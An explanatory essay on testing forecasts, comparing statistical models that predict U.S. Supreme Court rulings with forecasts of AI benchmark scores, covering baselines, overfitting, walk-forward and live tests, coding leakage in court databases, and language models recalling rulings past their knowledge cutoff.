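# Testing forecasts of AI benchmark scores the way Supreme Court prediction models are tested

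## Court rulings and benchmark scores as things to predict

Researchers have built statistical models that predict how the U.S. Supreme Court will rule in pending cases. Other forecasters predict how future artificial intelligence (AI) systems will score on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare them. Rulings and scores both become public later, so anyone can then check a dated prediction against the result.

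Most scholarship on the Supreme Court explains rulings that are already known. In 2002 two political scientists and two law professors instead set out to forecast every case of the Court's term. Their statistical model predicted 75 percent of case outcomes correctly, compared with 59.1 percent for legal experts. Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004) gave their reason for forecasting in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*: "The best test of an explanatory theory is its ability to predict future events." Someone explaining a known ruling can keep adjusting the explanation until it fits, which is impossible when the ruling does not exist yet.

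### From petition to ruling

The Court has nine Justices and mostly hears appeals. The side that lost in a federal appeals court or a state's highest court asks the Court to review the ruling by filing a petition for a writ of certiorari. Four Justices must vote to take a case, according to U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures*. The Supreme Court of the United States' *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025) reports 3,856 filings and 73 argued cases for October Term 2024. An October Term (OT) is the Court's working year, which starts on the first Monday in October and is named for the year it starts, so OT2024 ended in the summer of 2025.

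Once the Court accepts a case, both sides file written briefs. Their lawyers then argue before the Justices for about half an hour each, between October and April. The Justices vote in a private conference within days of the argument. One of them writes the opinion, and the Court normally releases it by late June or early July. Until then, the Justices can change their votes. On rare occasions, one switches sides after reading the drafts, and what began as the dissent becomes the ruling.

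Affirming a lower court's judgment leaves it in place, and reversing it overturns it. Most rulings fit one of these terms, but some fit neither. In OT2024 the Court dismissed three cases after argument because it decided it should not have taken them. It split four to four over a religious charter school in Oklahoma, and a tie leaves the lower ruling standing. It also ordered a second argument in a Louisiana voting-rights dispute for the following term. The Supreme Court of the United States' *Granted & Noted List* (2025) includes all of these alongside the ordinary results.

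A forecaster needs a rule for classifying rulings so that predictions can be marked right or wrong, and researchers have chosen different rules. Martin and colleagues counted a ruling as a reversal if the Court reversed any part of the judgment, or vacated (cancelled) it and sent the case back. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, counted a case as a reversal if more Justices voted to reverse than to affirm.

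The number of cases in a term depends on the counting method. In OT2024, the Court heard 73 cases in 62 arguments, because it joins related appeals, which produced 56 signed opinions. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates* lists 63 affirmances and reversals for the same term. *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* (Truscott and Feldman, 2025) lists 59 from the federal appeals courts alone, but three of those are a single ruling, *Trump v. CASA*, which reached the Court from three appeals courts at once. Recent terms have had about 55 to 90 cases, depending on the year and the method. In the 1980s, the Court issued signed decisions in more than 160 cases a year, according to the Brennan Center's *How Cases Get to the Supreme Court*.

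Katz and colleagues set out two things to predict in each case, the decision of the Court as a whole and the vote of each Justice. A case has one outcome and up to nine votes, with fewer than nine if a seat is empty or a Justice sits the case out. Martin and colleagues, for example, had 600 votes to mark in 67 cases, three short of the 603 that nine votes per case would have given. A typical term in the decade before Katz and colleagues wrote supplied about 700 votes, but these provide much less evidence than 700 separate cases would, because votes in the same case are correlated. The Justices were unanimous in 42 percent of the OT2024 cases that Truscott and Feldman tallied, and a forecaster who correctly predicts which way a unanimous case will go can get nine votes right from that one judgment.

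The Court is convenient for forecasters mainly because it publishes the questions it will decide long before it rules on them. On March 9, 2026, the Supreme Court of the United States' *Granted & Noted List* (2026) already included four cases for the term beginning that October, with their results left blank. In a calendar dated September 4, the Supreme Court of the United States (2026) later set *Republican National Committee v. Mi Familia Vota* for argument on December 8. The time available for forecasting varies. The Court ruled almost a year after accepting *United States v. Skrmetti*, on medical care for transgender minors, but only 30 days after accepting the TikTok case.

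That gap allows an *ex ante* forecast, meaning a prediction recorded and dated before the outcome exists. A provisional outcome exists once the Justices vote in conference, though nobody outside the room knows it. Martin and colleagues avoided this problem by posting all their forecasts before oral argument.

### Twenty old cases and ten new ones

To see why the order of events matters, suppose a student collects 20 decided cases, of which the Court reversed 14 and affirmed 6. For each case, she records which of the 13 federal appeals courts it came from, whether the federal government won there, and in which of the seven argument months the Court heard it. These cases are her training data, which she uses to build a rule for predicting rulings.

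Her simplest option is to ignore the three facts and always say "reverse", which is right 14 times out of 20. This is a baseline, a simple rule that any forecaster ought to beat. By Ballotpedia's count, the actual Court reversed in 71.4 percent of the cases it decided from OT2007 to OT2024, so a forecaster who scored 70 percent over those years would have done slightly worse than one who always said "reverse". The right baseline depends on the period. Katz and colleagues coded only about 40 percent of outcomes between 1816 and 2015 as reversals, so "affirm" was the better constant guess over that whole period.

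The student notices that the government had won below in five of her cases and that the Court affirmed four of those. So her second rule is to predict "affirm" when the government won below and "reverse" otherwise, which gets 17 of the 20 right. Her third rule uses all three facts she has about each case. She finds the past case with the same appeals court, government result and month, and predicts the same outcome. The three facts have 13, 2 and 7 possible values, which make 182 combinations. If no two of her 20 cases share a combination, the third rule gets all 20 right, because it amounts to a list of the answers.

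All three figures measure in-sample fit, which is how well a rule matches the data it came from. To find out how well her rules predict new rulings, the student needs test data, cases she keeps apart and uses only to score the rules. She waits for ten new rulings, and the Court reverses in seven. The government had won in the lower court in three of the ten, and the Court affirmed two of those. Few of the new cases match a stored combination, so for the rest her third rule uses the most similar old case.

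| Rule | Right on 20 old cases | Right on 10 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always reverse | 14 (70%) | 7 (70%) |
| Affirm if the government won below | 17 (85%) | 8 (80%) |
| Repeat the matching past case | 20 (100%) | 5 (50%) |

The right-hand column shows an out-of-sample test, which uses only cases that weren't used to build the model. The rule that looked perfect on the 20 old cases comes last here, below the baseline, because it was overfitted. It fit accidents of those cases, such as a run of affirmances in one January, that had no reason to recur. More facts and more flexibility always make overfitting easier, so a high in-sample figure is poor evidence by itself that a model can predict new cases.

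The second rule beat the baseline by one case, which is weak evidence that it is better. The two rules disagree only where the second one predicts "affirm", which happened three times, and it was right twice. A coin toss in those three cases would do at least that well half the time. An out-of-sample test protects against overfitting, but with so few cases the result could still be luck.

### What a benchmark score is

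Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark* adopts a definition of a benchmark as a dataset paired with a metric. Researchers treat the pair as representing some task or ability, and enough of them use it that it becomes a shared way to compare systems. For example, the dataset might be 200 mathematics problems with known answers, and the metric might be the percentage that a system gets right.

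To produce a score, a tester runs a program called a harness, which gives each problem to the AI model and collects the replies. A marking step then compares each reply with the stored answer, or runs the reply if it is computer code, and the metric turns the marks into one number. The tester also chooses the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, and the computing budget, which together form the test protocol. These details need to be recorded because a change of protocol can change the score of an unchanged model. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a format for recording them, with separate blocks for who produced a result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, what settings they used, and how to read the score.

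Only the Supreme Court announces its rulings, but several parties can publish an AI model's benchmark scores. The company that built the model usually publishes scores on the day it releases it, and outside testers and the people who run public leaderboards may add their own later. Metavert's *AI Benchmarks* points out that in most launches the developer chose the benchmarks, the harness, the budget and the number of attempts. Developers also use benchmarks to define a project's goals, according to Aspen Digital's *Benchmarks 101* (2025). A team has therefore often spent months trying to raise a score, whereas the Justices aren't trying to raise the reversal rate.

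The terms from the last section apply here too, but "training data" now has two meanings. An AI model's training data is the text and other material its developer built it from, which sometimes includes benchmark problems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site, where the top-scoring models are the ones that trained on that site. The scores are stable and reproducible but measure memory of particular solutions. This is the same problem as the student's third rule, except that the AI model has memorised the answers. For a person forecasting benchmark scores, the training data is the scores of earlier models, and the forecaster can overfit those too.

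Suppose the same student wants to forecast scores on an invented benchmark of 200 problems. Six AI models have come out at four-month intervals, scoring 20, 30, 35, 46, 52 and 61 percent, and a seventh is due in four months. Her baseline forecast is "no change", or 61 percent. A straight line fitted to the six scores comes within two percentage points of each and, extended one step, predicts 69 percent. A curve with six adjustable numbers can pass through every point exactly, but it predicts 141 percent, when the maximum possible score is 100. If the seventh model actually scores 66 percent, the line is off by 3 points, "no change" by 5 and the curve by 75.

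To forecast the score before release, the student has to record her predicted number along with the benchmark, the model or group of models, the protocol, whose published figure will count, and the date by which it has to appear. A court forecaster can find nearly all of the equivalent details for a case in the docket. Just as the Justices vote in a private conference before they announce a ruling, a developer may run the benchmark internally weeks before the launch. In that case, some people already know the outcome when an outsider writes down a guess.

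### The question

A researcher can freeze a Supreme Court prediction model in September, have it predict the term's rulings, and grade it in July. The Court chooses its cases without regard to the model, and a rule fixed beforehand determines which answers are right. The Court also answers nearly every question on time. Of the 62 arguments in October Term 2024, it had disposed of 61 by the end of June. Can a researcher grade forecasts of benchmark scores the same way, and if so, what could we learn from the grades?

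Whether a forecast can be graded depends largely on procedure. A developer can postpone a model, drop it, or report a different benchmark from the one the forecaster named, which may leave no result to compare with the forecast. Forecasters might deal with much of this by wording their questions carefully.

A good mark is evidence about next year only so far as next year resembles this one. Martin and colleagues warned that, although their model beat the experts over 68 cases, another term with other experts might well have gone differently. The Court at least changes slowly. The same nine Justices had sat together for eight terms before the 2002 forecasts, which gave the model 628 decided cases to use. The student's straight line is based on six scores, and extending it means assuming that whatever raised them by about eight points every four months will continue to do so. If developers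 find a better training method or spend more on computing, the line can fail however well it did last time. Statisticians call such a process non-stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour changes over time.

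## How to hold out the future when testing a model

The student waited for ten new rulings before she scored her rules. Most researchers who build court prediction models instead use existing rulings. They hide some from the model and count how many of those it predicts correctly. The test is informative about future rulings only if the researchers also hide all other information a forecaster would not have had at the time.

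### Identifying, categorising and forecasting

Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, distinguished three tasks that researchers have called prediction. Outcome identification means finding the verdict in a judgment that states it. Outcome-based categorisation means sorting finished judgments by their verdicts, using other parts of the text, such as the court's account of the facts. Outcome forecasting means predicting a ruling from material that existed before the court ruled. A lawyer with a pending case needs a forecast, because anyone can read the verdict in a finished judgment.

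Categorisation differs from forecasting, even though the researcher hides the verdict from the model, because the model reads an account of the facts that judges wrote after settling the disputes over evidence. Judges also select the facts that matter to the legal rule they are applying. For example, a court that is about to find a prison cell inhumanely cramped has a reason to report its floor area.

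*Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023 that tried to predict court decisions with machine learning. Only 12, about 7 percent, used data that would have been available before the judgment. Three more may have done so, but their data was private. The 12 papers reported scores between 56 and 79 percent, while other papers reported up to 98 percent for the European Court of Human Rights and 99 percent for French courts. Medvedeva's doctoral dissertation, *Identification, Categorisation and Forecasting of Court Decisions*, likewise found that most existing systems cannot forecast.

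Those papers covered different courts and years, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of using text from finished judgments. The European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights, allows a cleaner comparison. For roughly 15 to 20 percent of applications, it sends the government a summary of the applicant's complaint with a list of questions, and it publishes this document, often years before the judgment. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court*, trained three text-reading systems twice on the same cases to predict whether the court found any violation. One version of each system read the early summaries, and the other read the facts section of the final judgments.

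The researchers trained each system on cases from earlier years and tested it on the next year's. They reported F-scores, which run from 0 to 1 and reflect both how often the system was right when it predicted an outcome and how many of the cases with that outcome it found. They averaged the score over the two outcomes, "violation" and "no violation".

| Test year | Test cases | Early summaries (forecasting) | Final judgments (categorising) |
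|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 447 | 0.58–0.66 | 0.75–0.82 |
| 2017 | 503 | 0.64–0.66 | 0.78–0.84 |
| 2018 | 519 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.78–0.86 |
| 2019 | 540 | 0.60–0.65 | 0.79–0.92 |
| 2020 | 509 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.56–0.62 |

(Each range covers the three systems.)

In 2019 the system that scored 0.92 on the final judgments scored 0.64 on the early summaries of the same cases. The judgments' facts sections were slightly longer (about 2,000 words against 1,800), so Medvedeva and colleagues cut them to the same length and retested the simplest system. Its scores hardly changed, which suggested to them that the ruling had shaped how the court worded the facts. Some of the gap may instead exist because the early summary gives only the applicant's side. The government replies later, so a lawyer who had read both sides' filings would know more than the summary contains without knowing the ruling.

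In 2020 the advantage of the final judgments disappeared. The researchers checked the length of the cases, their vocabulary and the mix of countries, but found no explanation. The forecasts were also poor that year. The court found a violation in 342 of the 509 test cases, so always predicting a violation would have been right 67 percent of the time, while the best forecasting system was right 65 percent of the time. The researchers had trained the systems on equal numbers of both outcomes, which may have kept them from favouring the more common one.

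Both versions of this experiment trained on the past and tested on a later year, but only one tested forecasting. The other had leakage, meaning that the model received information about the outcome that it should not have had. Researchers therefore need to sort the cases by date and also check when the information about each case became available. Medvedeva and McBride argue that a model may still train on finished judgments, as long as the test gives it only what a real user would have had.

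### Four ways to test one docket

Suppose the student now has 100 decided cases, 20 from each of five terms. The Court reversed 16 in term 1, 16 in term 2, 12 in term 3, 4 in term 4 and 8 in term 5. These swings are larger than the real Court's, to make the effect easy to see. For each case, her model predicts whichever outcome was more common among the training cases from the same term. If there are no training cases from that term, it uses the latest term that has some.

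She begins with a random split, the usual method in machine learning. She shuffles the cases and hides five from each term, and by luck the hidden cases match each term's proportions. When the model predicts a hidden case from term 4, it can use the other 15 cases from that term, and the Court reversed in only three of them. It predicts "affirm" and gets four of the five hidden cases right. Over all five terms it gets 18 of 25 right, or 72 percent, while always predicting "reverse" gets 14.

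She kept every test case out of training, so this was a proper out-of-sample test. But the model learned that the Court had started affirming in term 4 from cases decided in the same months as the hidden ones, and from some decided later. A forecaster at the start of that term would have had none of those cases and no way to foresee the change. A random split can also separate cases that share a single ruling. For instance, the three appeals behind *Trump v. CASA* could land on both sides of the split, and the model would then train on the same ruling it is tested on.

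Splitting individual votes at random is riskier still, because the model may be trained on eight Justices' votes in a case and tested only on the ninth. Katz and colleagues made a related objection to a 2011 model by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, which needed some of the votes in a case to predict the others, even though nobody has those votes before the Court rules.

The simplest repair is a single cut-off date. The student trains the model on terms 1 to 3 and tests it on terms 4 and 5. This is a temporal holdout, an out-of-sample test in which every test case is later than every training case. The model's latest training term is term 3, when the Court mostly reversed, so it predicts "reverse" 40 times and is right 12 times, or 30 percent. The score depends heavily on the cut-off date. If she had put it after term 4, the model would have predicted "affirm" throughout term 5 and scored 60 percent.

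A walk-forward test uses several cutoff dates instead of one. She predicts term 2 from term 1, then retrains and predicts term 3 from terms 1 and 2, and so on through term 5. The model gets 16, 12, 4 and 12 cases right, which is 44 of 80, or 55 percent. She can also see that it does badly in term 4, when the Court changed direction, and recovers in term 5, after training on the term 4 rulings.

Both of these tests are backtests, which imitate forecasting after the outcomes are known. For a live forward test, she freezes the model after term 5 and publishes its predictions for all 20 cases of term 6 before the Court rules on any of them. The model predicts "affirm" every time. The Court reverses 11, so the model gets nine right.

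| Design | Training cases | Test cases | Her model | Always reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 75 from terms 1–5 | 25 from terms 1–5 | 72% | 56% |
| Single cut-off | Terms 1–3 | Terms 4–5 | 30% | 30% |
| Walk-forward | All earlier terms, each time | Terms 2–5 in turn | 55% | 50% |
| Live forward | Terms 1–5 | Term 6 | 45% | 55% |

Of the three backtests, the walk-forward test gave the best estimate for term 6, about 11 right answers out of 20. The model got 9, and chance could easily explain a shortfall of two. The random split gave an estimate of 14.

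Even in a careful walk-forward test, the researcher's knowledge of past outcomes can influence the model. The student knew the outcomes of all five terms when she designed hers. If she had tried twenty models and reported the one with the best walk-forward score, some of that score would have been luck. In a live test, the cases haven't been decided yet, so she can't choose a model by how well it predicts them. Medvedeva and McBride recommend this design, in which researchers collect data on pending cases and wait for the judgments, as the most dependable protection against flawed results. Live testing is slow because a Supreme Court term now supplies only about 60 cases. The best-known live test for the Court is still the 2002 test by Martin and colleagues.

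### Two centuries, one term at a time

Katz and colleagues ran a walk-forward test on about 28,000 cases and more than 240,000 individual votes from 1816 to 2015. They used the 25 years before 1816 only as training data. Their data came from the Supreme Court Database, in which scholars have coded the Court's decisions by subject, parties, outcome and many other variables.

The central rule for testing the Supreme Court model is that it may train only on votes from terms earlier than the one being predicted, called T*. For a case that the Court heard in January 2010, during October Term 2009, the training data stopped at the end of October Term 2008 and so excluded even the rulings issued in November and December 2009. A live forecaster could have used those rulings, so the test was stricter than it needed to be in this respect.

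The model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. A decision tree sorts past votes by a chain of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether the case came from a particular appeals court, and the next whether the Justice had usually voted to reverse. Each chain ends in a group of similar votes, and the tree predicts that group's most common outcome. A single tree overfits easily, so a random forest grows many, each from a random sample of the votes and the questions, and averages their predictions.

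Katz and colleagues started with 125 trees, five for each of the 25 training years, and added five more every term. When a Justice joined or left, they trained a new forest. They also tried training a new forest every term with newly tuned settings. This was slightly more accurate, but it took much more computing, and the predictions were less stable from year to year.

By 2015 the training data had 1,501 features, or columns of information, for each vote. Many describe the case, including the parties, the subject, the lower court, what that court decided and the month of argument. Others concern timing, such as whether the Court heard the case a second time and how long it took to rule. The rest cover the Justices' track records, including how often each had voted to reverse, how often each had dissented, how liberal or conservative their past votes had been, and how far each Justice's usual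 political direction was from that of the lower court's ruling. The forest predicts each vote separately, and the model predicts a reversal when most of the predicted votes are to reverse.

The model predicted 70.2 percent of cases correctly. Its reported accuracy on votes was 71.9 percent, although the breakdown by reversing and not reversing works out at about 70 percent. It identified 83 percent of the cases in which the Court did not reverse, but only half of the reversals.

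Katz and colleagues compared the model with three baselines. One, "always reverse," is the common wisdom among lawyers. It suits the recent Court, which reversed in 63 percent of cases over the 35 terms before the study, but not the whole period. Another, with infinite memory, predicts whichever outcome has been most common since the records began. It suits the recent Court poorly because it still predicts "affirm." Votes to affirm outnumber votes to reverse by about 20,000 in the full record, so at the current 700 or so votes a year, the Justices would have to vote unanimously to reverse every case for about 29 years before this baseline predicted "reverse."

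The third baseline predicts the most common outcome of the last ten terms. It adapts when the Court changes, but slowly enough that one odd year has little effect. It also had an unfair advantage, because the researchers chose ten terms after checking which number worked best over the whole history, which nobody could have known in 1850.

| Method, 1816–2015 | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
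| Random forest | 70.2% | 71.9% |
| Most common outcome of the last ten terms | 67.5% | 66.2% |
| Never reverse | 59.6% | 62.1% |
| Always reverse | 40.4% | 37.9% |

(The last two rows follow from the study's counts of outcomes.)

The forest beat the ten-term memory by 2.7 percentage points on cases, or about 760 extra correct predictions in two centuries, roughly four a year. Over the most recent century, the margin was nearly five points. Katz and colleagues compared the two methods term by term and found that a difference this consistent would rarely arise by luck. They also report that the model beats a coin toss by a very large margin, but so does a rule that always predicts the Court won't reverse.

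The forest had trouble outperforming the ten-term memory baseline for several decades after 1816. It did so consistently only after the Civil War, especially from 1888, when Melville Fuller became Chief Justice. The researchers suggest that the forest needed more than 25 years of training data and that the Court's behaviour became steadier.

Under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005, the model did worse relative to both the ten-term memory and "always reverse". Katz and colleagues read this as a sign that the Roberts Court is less predictable than the Courts just before it, but they could not tell whether the Court had changed systematically. The training data may also be partly responsible, since it goes back to 1791 and contains mostly votes to affirm, while the Roberts Court reverses in about seven cases out of ten. The drop matters for forecasting next term because it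 came in the most recent years of the test, whereas the 70.2 percent is an average over two centuries, most of that time unlike the present.

### How much of it was known in advance

Katz and colleagues say their model uses only data available before each decision. Medvedeva and colleagues accept that the variables are available in advance "in principle", and Medvedeva and McBride discuss the study alongside others with suitable data. But the study was a backtest, so none of its 28,000 predictions was made before the decision it predicted. Katz and colleagues knew the history when they designed the study, and they chose random forests partly because these did better than the alternatives in their own trials.

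One feature is the time between oral argument and decision. They included it because they had noticed that the Court's quickest rulings in the previous three terms were nearly all unanimous. The full delay is known only on the day of the ruling. They defend using it on the grounds that a live forecaster can start the count at zero and update it while the case is pending, so the forecast changes as the weeks pass.

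That works for a forecast someone revises until the last day, but not for one published before argument, when every case has a delay of zero. Even the revised forecast would differ from the backtest, in which the model had the true final delay for every case. If a case has been pending for 40 days, the live model would treat it like past cases that the Court decided after 40 days, though the Court may be months from deciding it.

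Scholars assign the database codes after the Court has ruled, often by reading its opinion, so the codes may include information that wasn't available before the ruling. Four of the study's variables deserve a closer look for this reason.

| Variable | How the database assigns it | Known before the ruling? |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for taking the case | From the reason the Court gives, including "no reason given" | Usually not in this form |
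| Dissent in the lower court | Only if the majority opinion mentions it | The dissent is, the mention isn't |
| Subject of the case | From the Court's own statements about the case | Roughly |
| Political direction of the lower court's ruling | Mostly worked out from the Supreme Court's own ruling | Usually, but this method needs the outcome |

The Supreme Court Database has 13 codes for the reason the Court took a case, such as a conflict between federal courts. The Court usually gives this reason in its final opinion. Narechania (2022), in *Certiorari In Important Cases*, had to search thousands of opinions to study these reasons. A forecaster can guess the reason from the petition, but the code records what the Court later wrote in its opinion.

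Whether a lower-court judge dissented is public long before the Supreme Court rules. But according to the Supreme Court Database's *Lower Court Disagreement* page, coders record a dissent only if the Supreme Court's majority opinion mentions it. Justices who reverse a decision may be more likely to mention a lower-court judge who agreed with them. If so, the database entry contains information about the outcome beyond whether a judge dissented.

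The political direction of the lower court's ruling is the most troubling of the four, because it is central to how the model compares a Justice with the court under review. In principle it can be known before the Supreme Court rules, but the Supreme Court Database's *Lower Court Disposition Direction* page sets out a rule that infers it from the Supreme Court's decision. The rule gives the lower court the same direction as the Supreme Court if the Supreme Court affirmed, and the opposite direction if it reversed.

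This can do harm if coders let who won a case influence the subject they assign to it. Harvey and Woodruff (2013), in *Confirmation Bias in the United States Supreme Court Judicial Database*, found evidence that they do. In a sample of comparable cases, the subject code depended partly on the outcome and on the Court's known political preferences. A post on the political science site Good Authority explains how this could happen, using a 1969 case about a business agreement between two newspapers. A ruling for the newspapers counts as liberal if the subject is free speech and as conservative if it is antitrust law.

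Suppose that a lower court ruled for two such newspapers and that a liberal Supreme Court is reviewing the decision. If the Court reverses, a coder who expects liberal rulings from it may choose antitrust, which makes the reversal liberal and the lower court's ruling conservative. If the Court affirms, the same coder may choose free speech, which makes both rulings liberal. A model that expects liberal Justices to overturn conservative rulings and uphold liberal ones would then predict both results correctly, but only because the coding of the lower court's ruling depended on the outcome.

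We don't know how much these codes raised the 70.2 percent accuracy. Many of the other features, such as the parties and the month of argument, are harmless, and there may be few biased cases. Because Katz and colleagues published their code and data, someone could rerun the test without the four variables and the delay to see how far the accuracy falls. A better check would be to have people code pending cases from the petition and the lower court's opinion, as a live forecaster must.

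The database's coding of old cases also relies on hindsight. According to the Supreme Court Database, its subject list began with the Court of the 1950s, and coders assign older rulings to whichever category today's Court would think fits best. A forecaster in 1850 could not have had these data. The early part of the test is therefore a study of whether the Court's behaviour had patterns, and the last few terms come closest to a test of forecasting.

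### When the model may remember the ruling

A researcher can inspect every column that went into a random forest, but can't do the same with the training data of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The training data, much of it from the web, ends at a date known as the knowledge cutoff. If it includes news of a ruling, the model may reproduce the outcome when a researcher asks it to "predict" the case, even if the prompt leaves out the judgment.

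Zhang and Stadie (2026) argue in *TEMPO* that telling a model to ignore anything after a certain date fails when the later facts bear directly on the question, which is when ignoring them matters most. Deleting the knowledge doesn't solve the problem either, because the same ruling is legitimate evidence for a forecast dated a month after it but not for one dated a month before.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, tried to measure how much such knowledge influences predictions. They had language models write out the reasons for their predictions, split those reasons into single claims, and checked when each claim first became public. They then estimated each claim's influence by asking for the prediction again with different subsets of the claims. The leakage rate is the share of total influence that comes from claims dated after the forecast. If three claims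 account for 50, 30 and 20 percent of the influence, and only the second is dated after the forecast, the leakage rate is 30 percent.

Zhang and colleagues first tested three language models on 1,942 general forecasting questions whose answers predated the models' knowledge cutoffs. Even when the models were told to use only earlier information, the leakage rate was between 1.0 and 5.2 percent. On 827 questions whose answers came after the cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized them, the rate was 0.6 percent or less. Zhang and colleagues attribute this remaining leakage to claims the models made up.

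Letting the models search the web raised the leakage rate on the later questions to between 17 and 19 percent, even though the search tool was set to return only pages from before the forecast date. Web pages often carry the wrong date, and publishers update old pages with new facts, so a date-limited search can still give the model the answer during a backtest.

The effect on accuracy was small for court cases. Zhang and colleagues tested one model, Qwen3.5-35B, on 100 cases that they describe as recent Supreme Court cases, and set each forecast between oral argument and the ruling. The model gave the probability that the petitioner, the party asking for review, would win. They scored each answer as one minus the squared error, so scores range from 0 for certainty in the wrong outcome to 1 for certainty in the right one.

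| Method | Average score | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore later facts | 0.815 | 11.7% |
| Same, with the model checking its own claims | 0.813 | 5.6% |
| Date-limited web search | 0.835 | 32.5% |
| Web search plus a check on every claim | 0.818 | 5.9% |

Halving the leakage rate barely changed the score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that precedent and the earlier history of a case supply most of the information needed for the model's predictions. But when the model ranked shares by their returns during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, removing the leaked claims lowered its score from 0.704 to 0.602.

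The researchers' worked example shows how an average can hide a bad leak. Joyce Hargress had appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, after the government refused her disability benefits. This was not a Supreme Court case, so the legal set was evidently broader than described. The forecast date was December 29, 2017, and the court ruled against her on February 27, 2018. The model was told to ignore facts from after the forecast date, but it put her chance of winning at zero, and all five of its reasons described the court's decision. When the researchers removed those claims and made it try again, it gave 15 percent.

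The leakage rate fell from 100 percent to zero, but the score fell only from 1 to 0.98 because the case was easy to predict anyway. The model may have invented some of what it seemed to recall, since it dated the decision to January 11, more than six weeks too early. Either way, its certainty did not come from weighing the evidence available in December.

The difference in average scores may also be small because removing leaked claims from the model's written reasons leaves the knowledge itself in the model, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The model might omit every mention of a ruling and still lean towards the right answer. Comparing cases from before and after the knowledge cutoff is the direct way to check. Zhang and Stadie did this with two models, using 100 older cases from the Supreme Court and federal appeals courts, and 90 with outcomes after February 2026.

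When only told to ignore later facts, Qwen3-30B averaged 0.757 on the older cases and 0.707 on the new ones, while Qwen3.5-35B averaged 0.675 and 0.647. Both did better on the older cases, whose outcomes they could have seen, which is consistent with memory having helped. But the two sets contain different cases, and the new ones may have been harder. Zhang and Stadie treat the scores on new cases as the floor for a model with no knowledge of the outcome. That floor is low, since answering 50 percent every time would score 0.75, better than either model did on the new cases.

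They also trained the models to avoid the problem. A model answers each question several times. If any answer cites a fact from after the forecast date, the model is rewarded only for citing fewer such facts. Once none do, it is rewarded for accuracy. On the older court cases, the share of claims from after the forecast date fell from about 2 percent to below 1 percent, and the scores rose to 0.804 and 0.741. This check, too, covers only what the model writes down.

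Testing a model on rulings issued after its knowledge cutoff, with web search switched off, avoids these doubts, but newer models have later cutoffs, which rule out more of the existing cases. Zhang and Stadie put the knowledge cutoff of Qwen3-30B at about March 2025 and that of Qwen3.5-35B at about February 2026, so the Supreme Court's June 2025 rulings are fair test cases for the first model but not the second. Those rulings can still be used to test any forecaster whose predictions were published before June 2025.

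## The gap between fitting past rulings and predicting new ones

A Supreme Court prediction model usually scores higher on the cases its makers used to develop it than on the next term's rulings. Overfitting explains part of the drop. Researchers can also inflate a score by choosing whichever version of the model does best on the test cases, or by training it on some of a term's cases and testing it on the rest. A careful test avoids this inflation, but a model that passes one can still do worse later because the Court changes as Justices leave and new kinds of dispute arrive.

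### Where the accuracy goes

Suppose the student builds a new model from several terms of cases and scores it five times. The Court reverses in 65 percent of cases every term, so always predicting a reversal scores 65 percent each time.

| Cases she scores the model on | Accuracy | Cause of the latest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Its training cases | 94% | |
| Shuffled cases that she also used to choose between versions | 82% | Overfitting |
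| Shuffled cases she had never used | 77% | Tuning on the test set |
| The next term | 71% | No training cases from the same term |
| The term four years after that, without retraining | 65% | Change in the Court |

Her model led the baseline by 29 points on its own training cases and ends level with it.

Tuning on the test set is easy to miss because every version of the model trains only on the training cases. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 70 percent, on a test set of 60 cases. The average version gets 42 right. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring version gets about 48 right, or 80 percent. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the top score is usually inflated by less than this. The researcher can avoid the inflation by choosing a version on one set of cases, called a validation set, and scoring only that version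 on another.

Cases from the same term share conditions that affect many rulings. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) gives as examples the executive branch's attitude to the Court, the public mood and relations among the Justices. A random split lets a model exploit these shared conditions, as the student's earlier split did.

Conditions shared by cases from the same term help a model only if the Court's behavior varies between terms, so their effect is hard to separate from the effect of changes in the Court. One difference is how long the two last. A public mood that passes within a year is gone before a forecaster can train on it, whereas a new Justice may stay for decades, long enough for a retrained model to adapt. To measure the value of same-term cases directly, a researcher can keep the test cases fixed and train the model twice, once on earlier terms only and once on the same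 number of cases, including some from the test term.

Accuracy can also fall for a reason unrelated to the model's skill. If the Court reverses in 75 percent of cases one year and 60 percent the next, any model that tends to predict "reverse" will do worse. Researchers therefore need to report the baseline's score on the same cases.

### The same cases, shuffled and in date order

A few experiments have tested the same method on the same cases twice, once with a random split and once with the later cases held out. For the European Court of Human Rights, a simple text classifier predicted violations of nine articles of the Convention with an average accuracy of 75 percent. When it had to predict later cases from earlier ones, its averages were between 58 and 68 percent.

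The classifier also averaged 65 percent when given only the judges' surnames. The judge from the accused country always sits on the case, so the surnames partly reveal which country that is. They also show roughly when the court heard the case, since judges serve for nine years.

In *PILOT*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison on the same court, but predicted which articles the court would find a state had violated. They used BERT, an early language model, and reported F-scores that pool decisions across all articles.

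| How they split the cases | Score on training cases | Score on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| By date | 0.737 | 0.677 |

The random split shows almost no overfitting and implies a score of about 0.80 on new cases, but the score on later cases was 0.12 lower. About half of that difference appears in the training scores, which suggests that the older cases were harder to fit. The other half is the drop in score from the older training cases to the newer test cases. Cao and colleagues conclude that patterns from earlier cases don't fully carry over to later ones.

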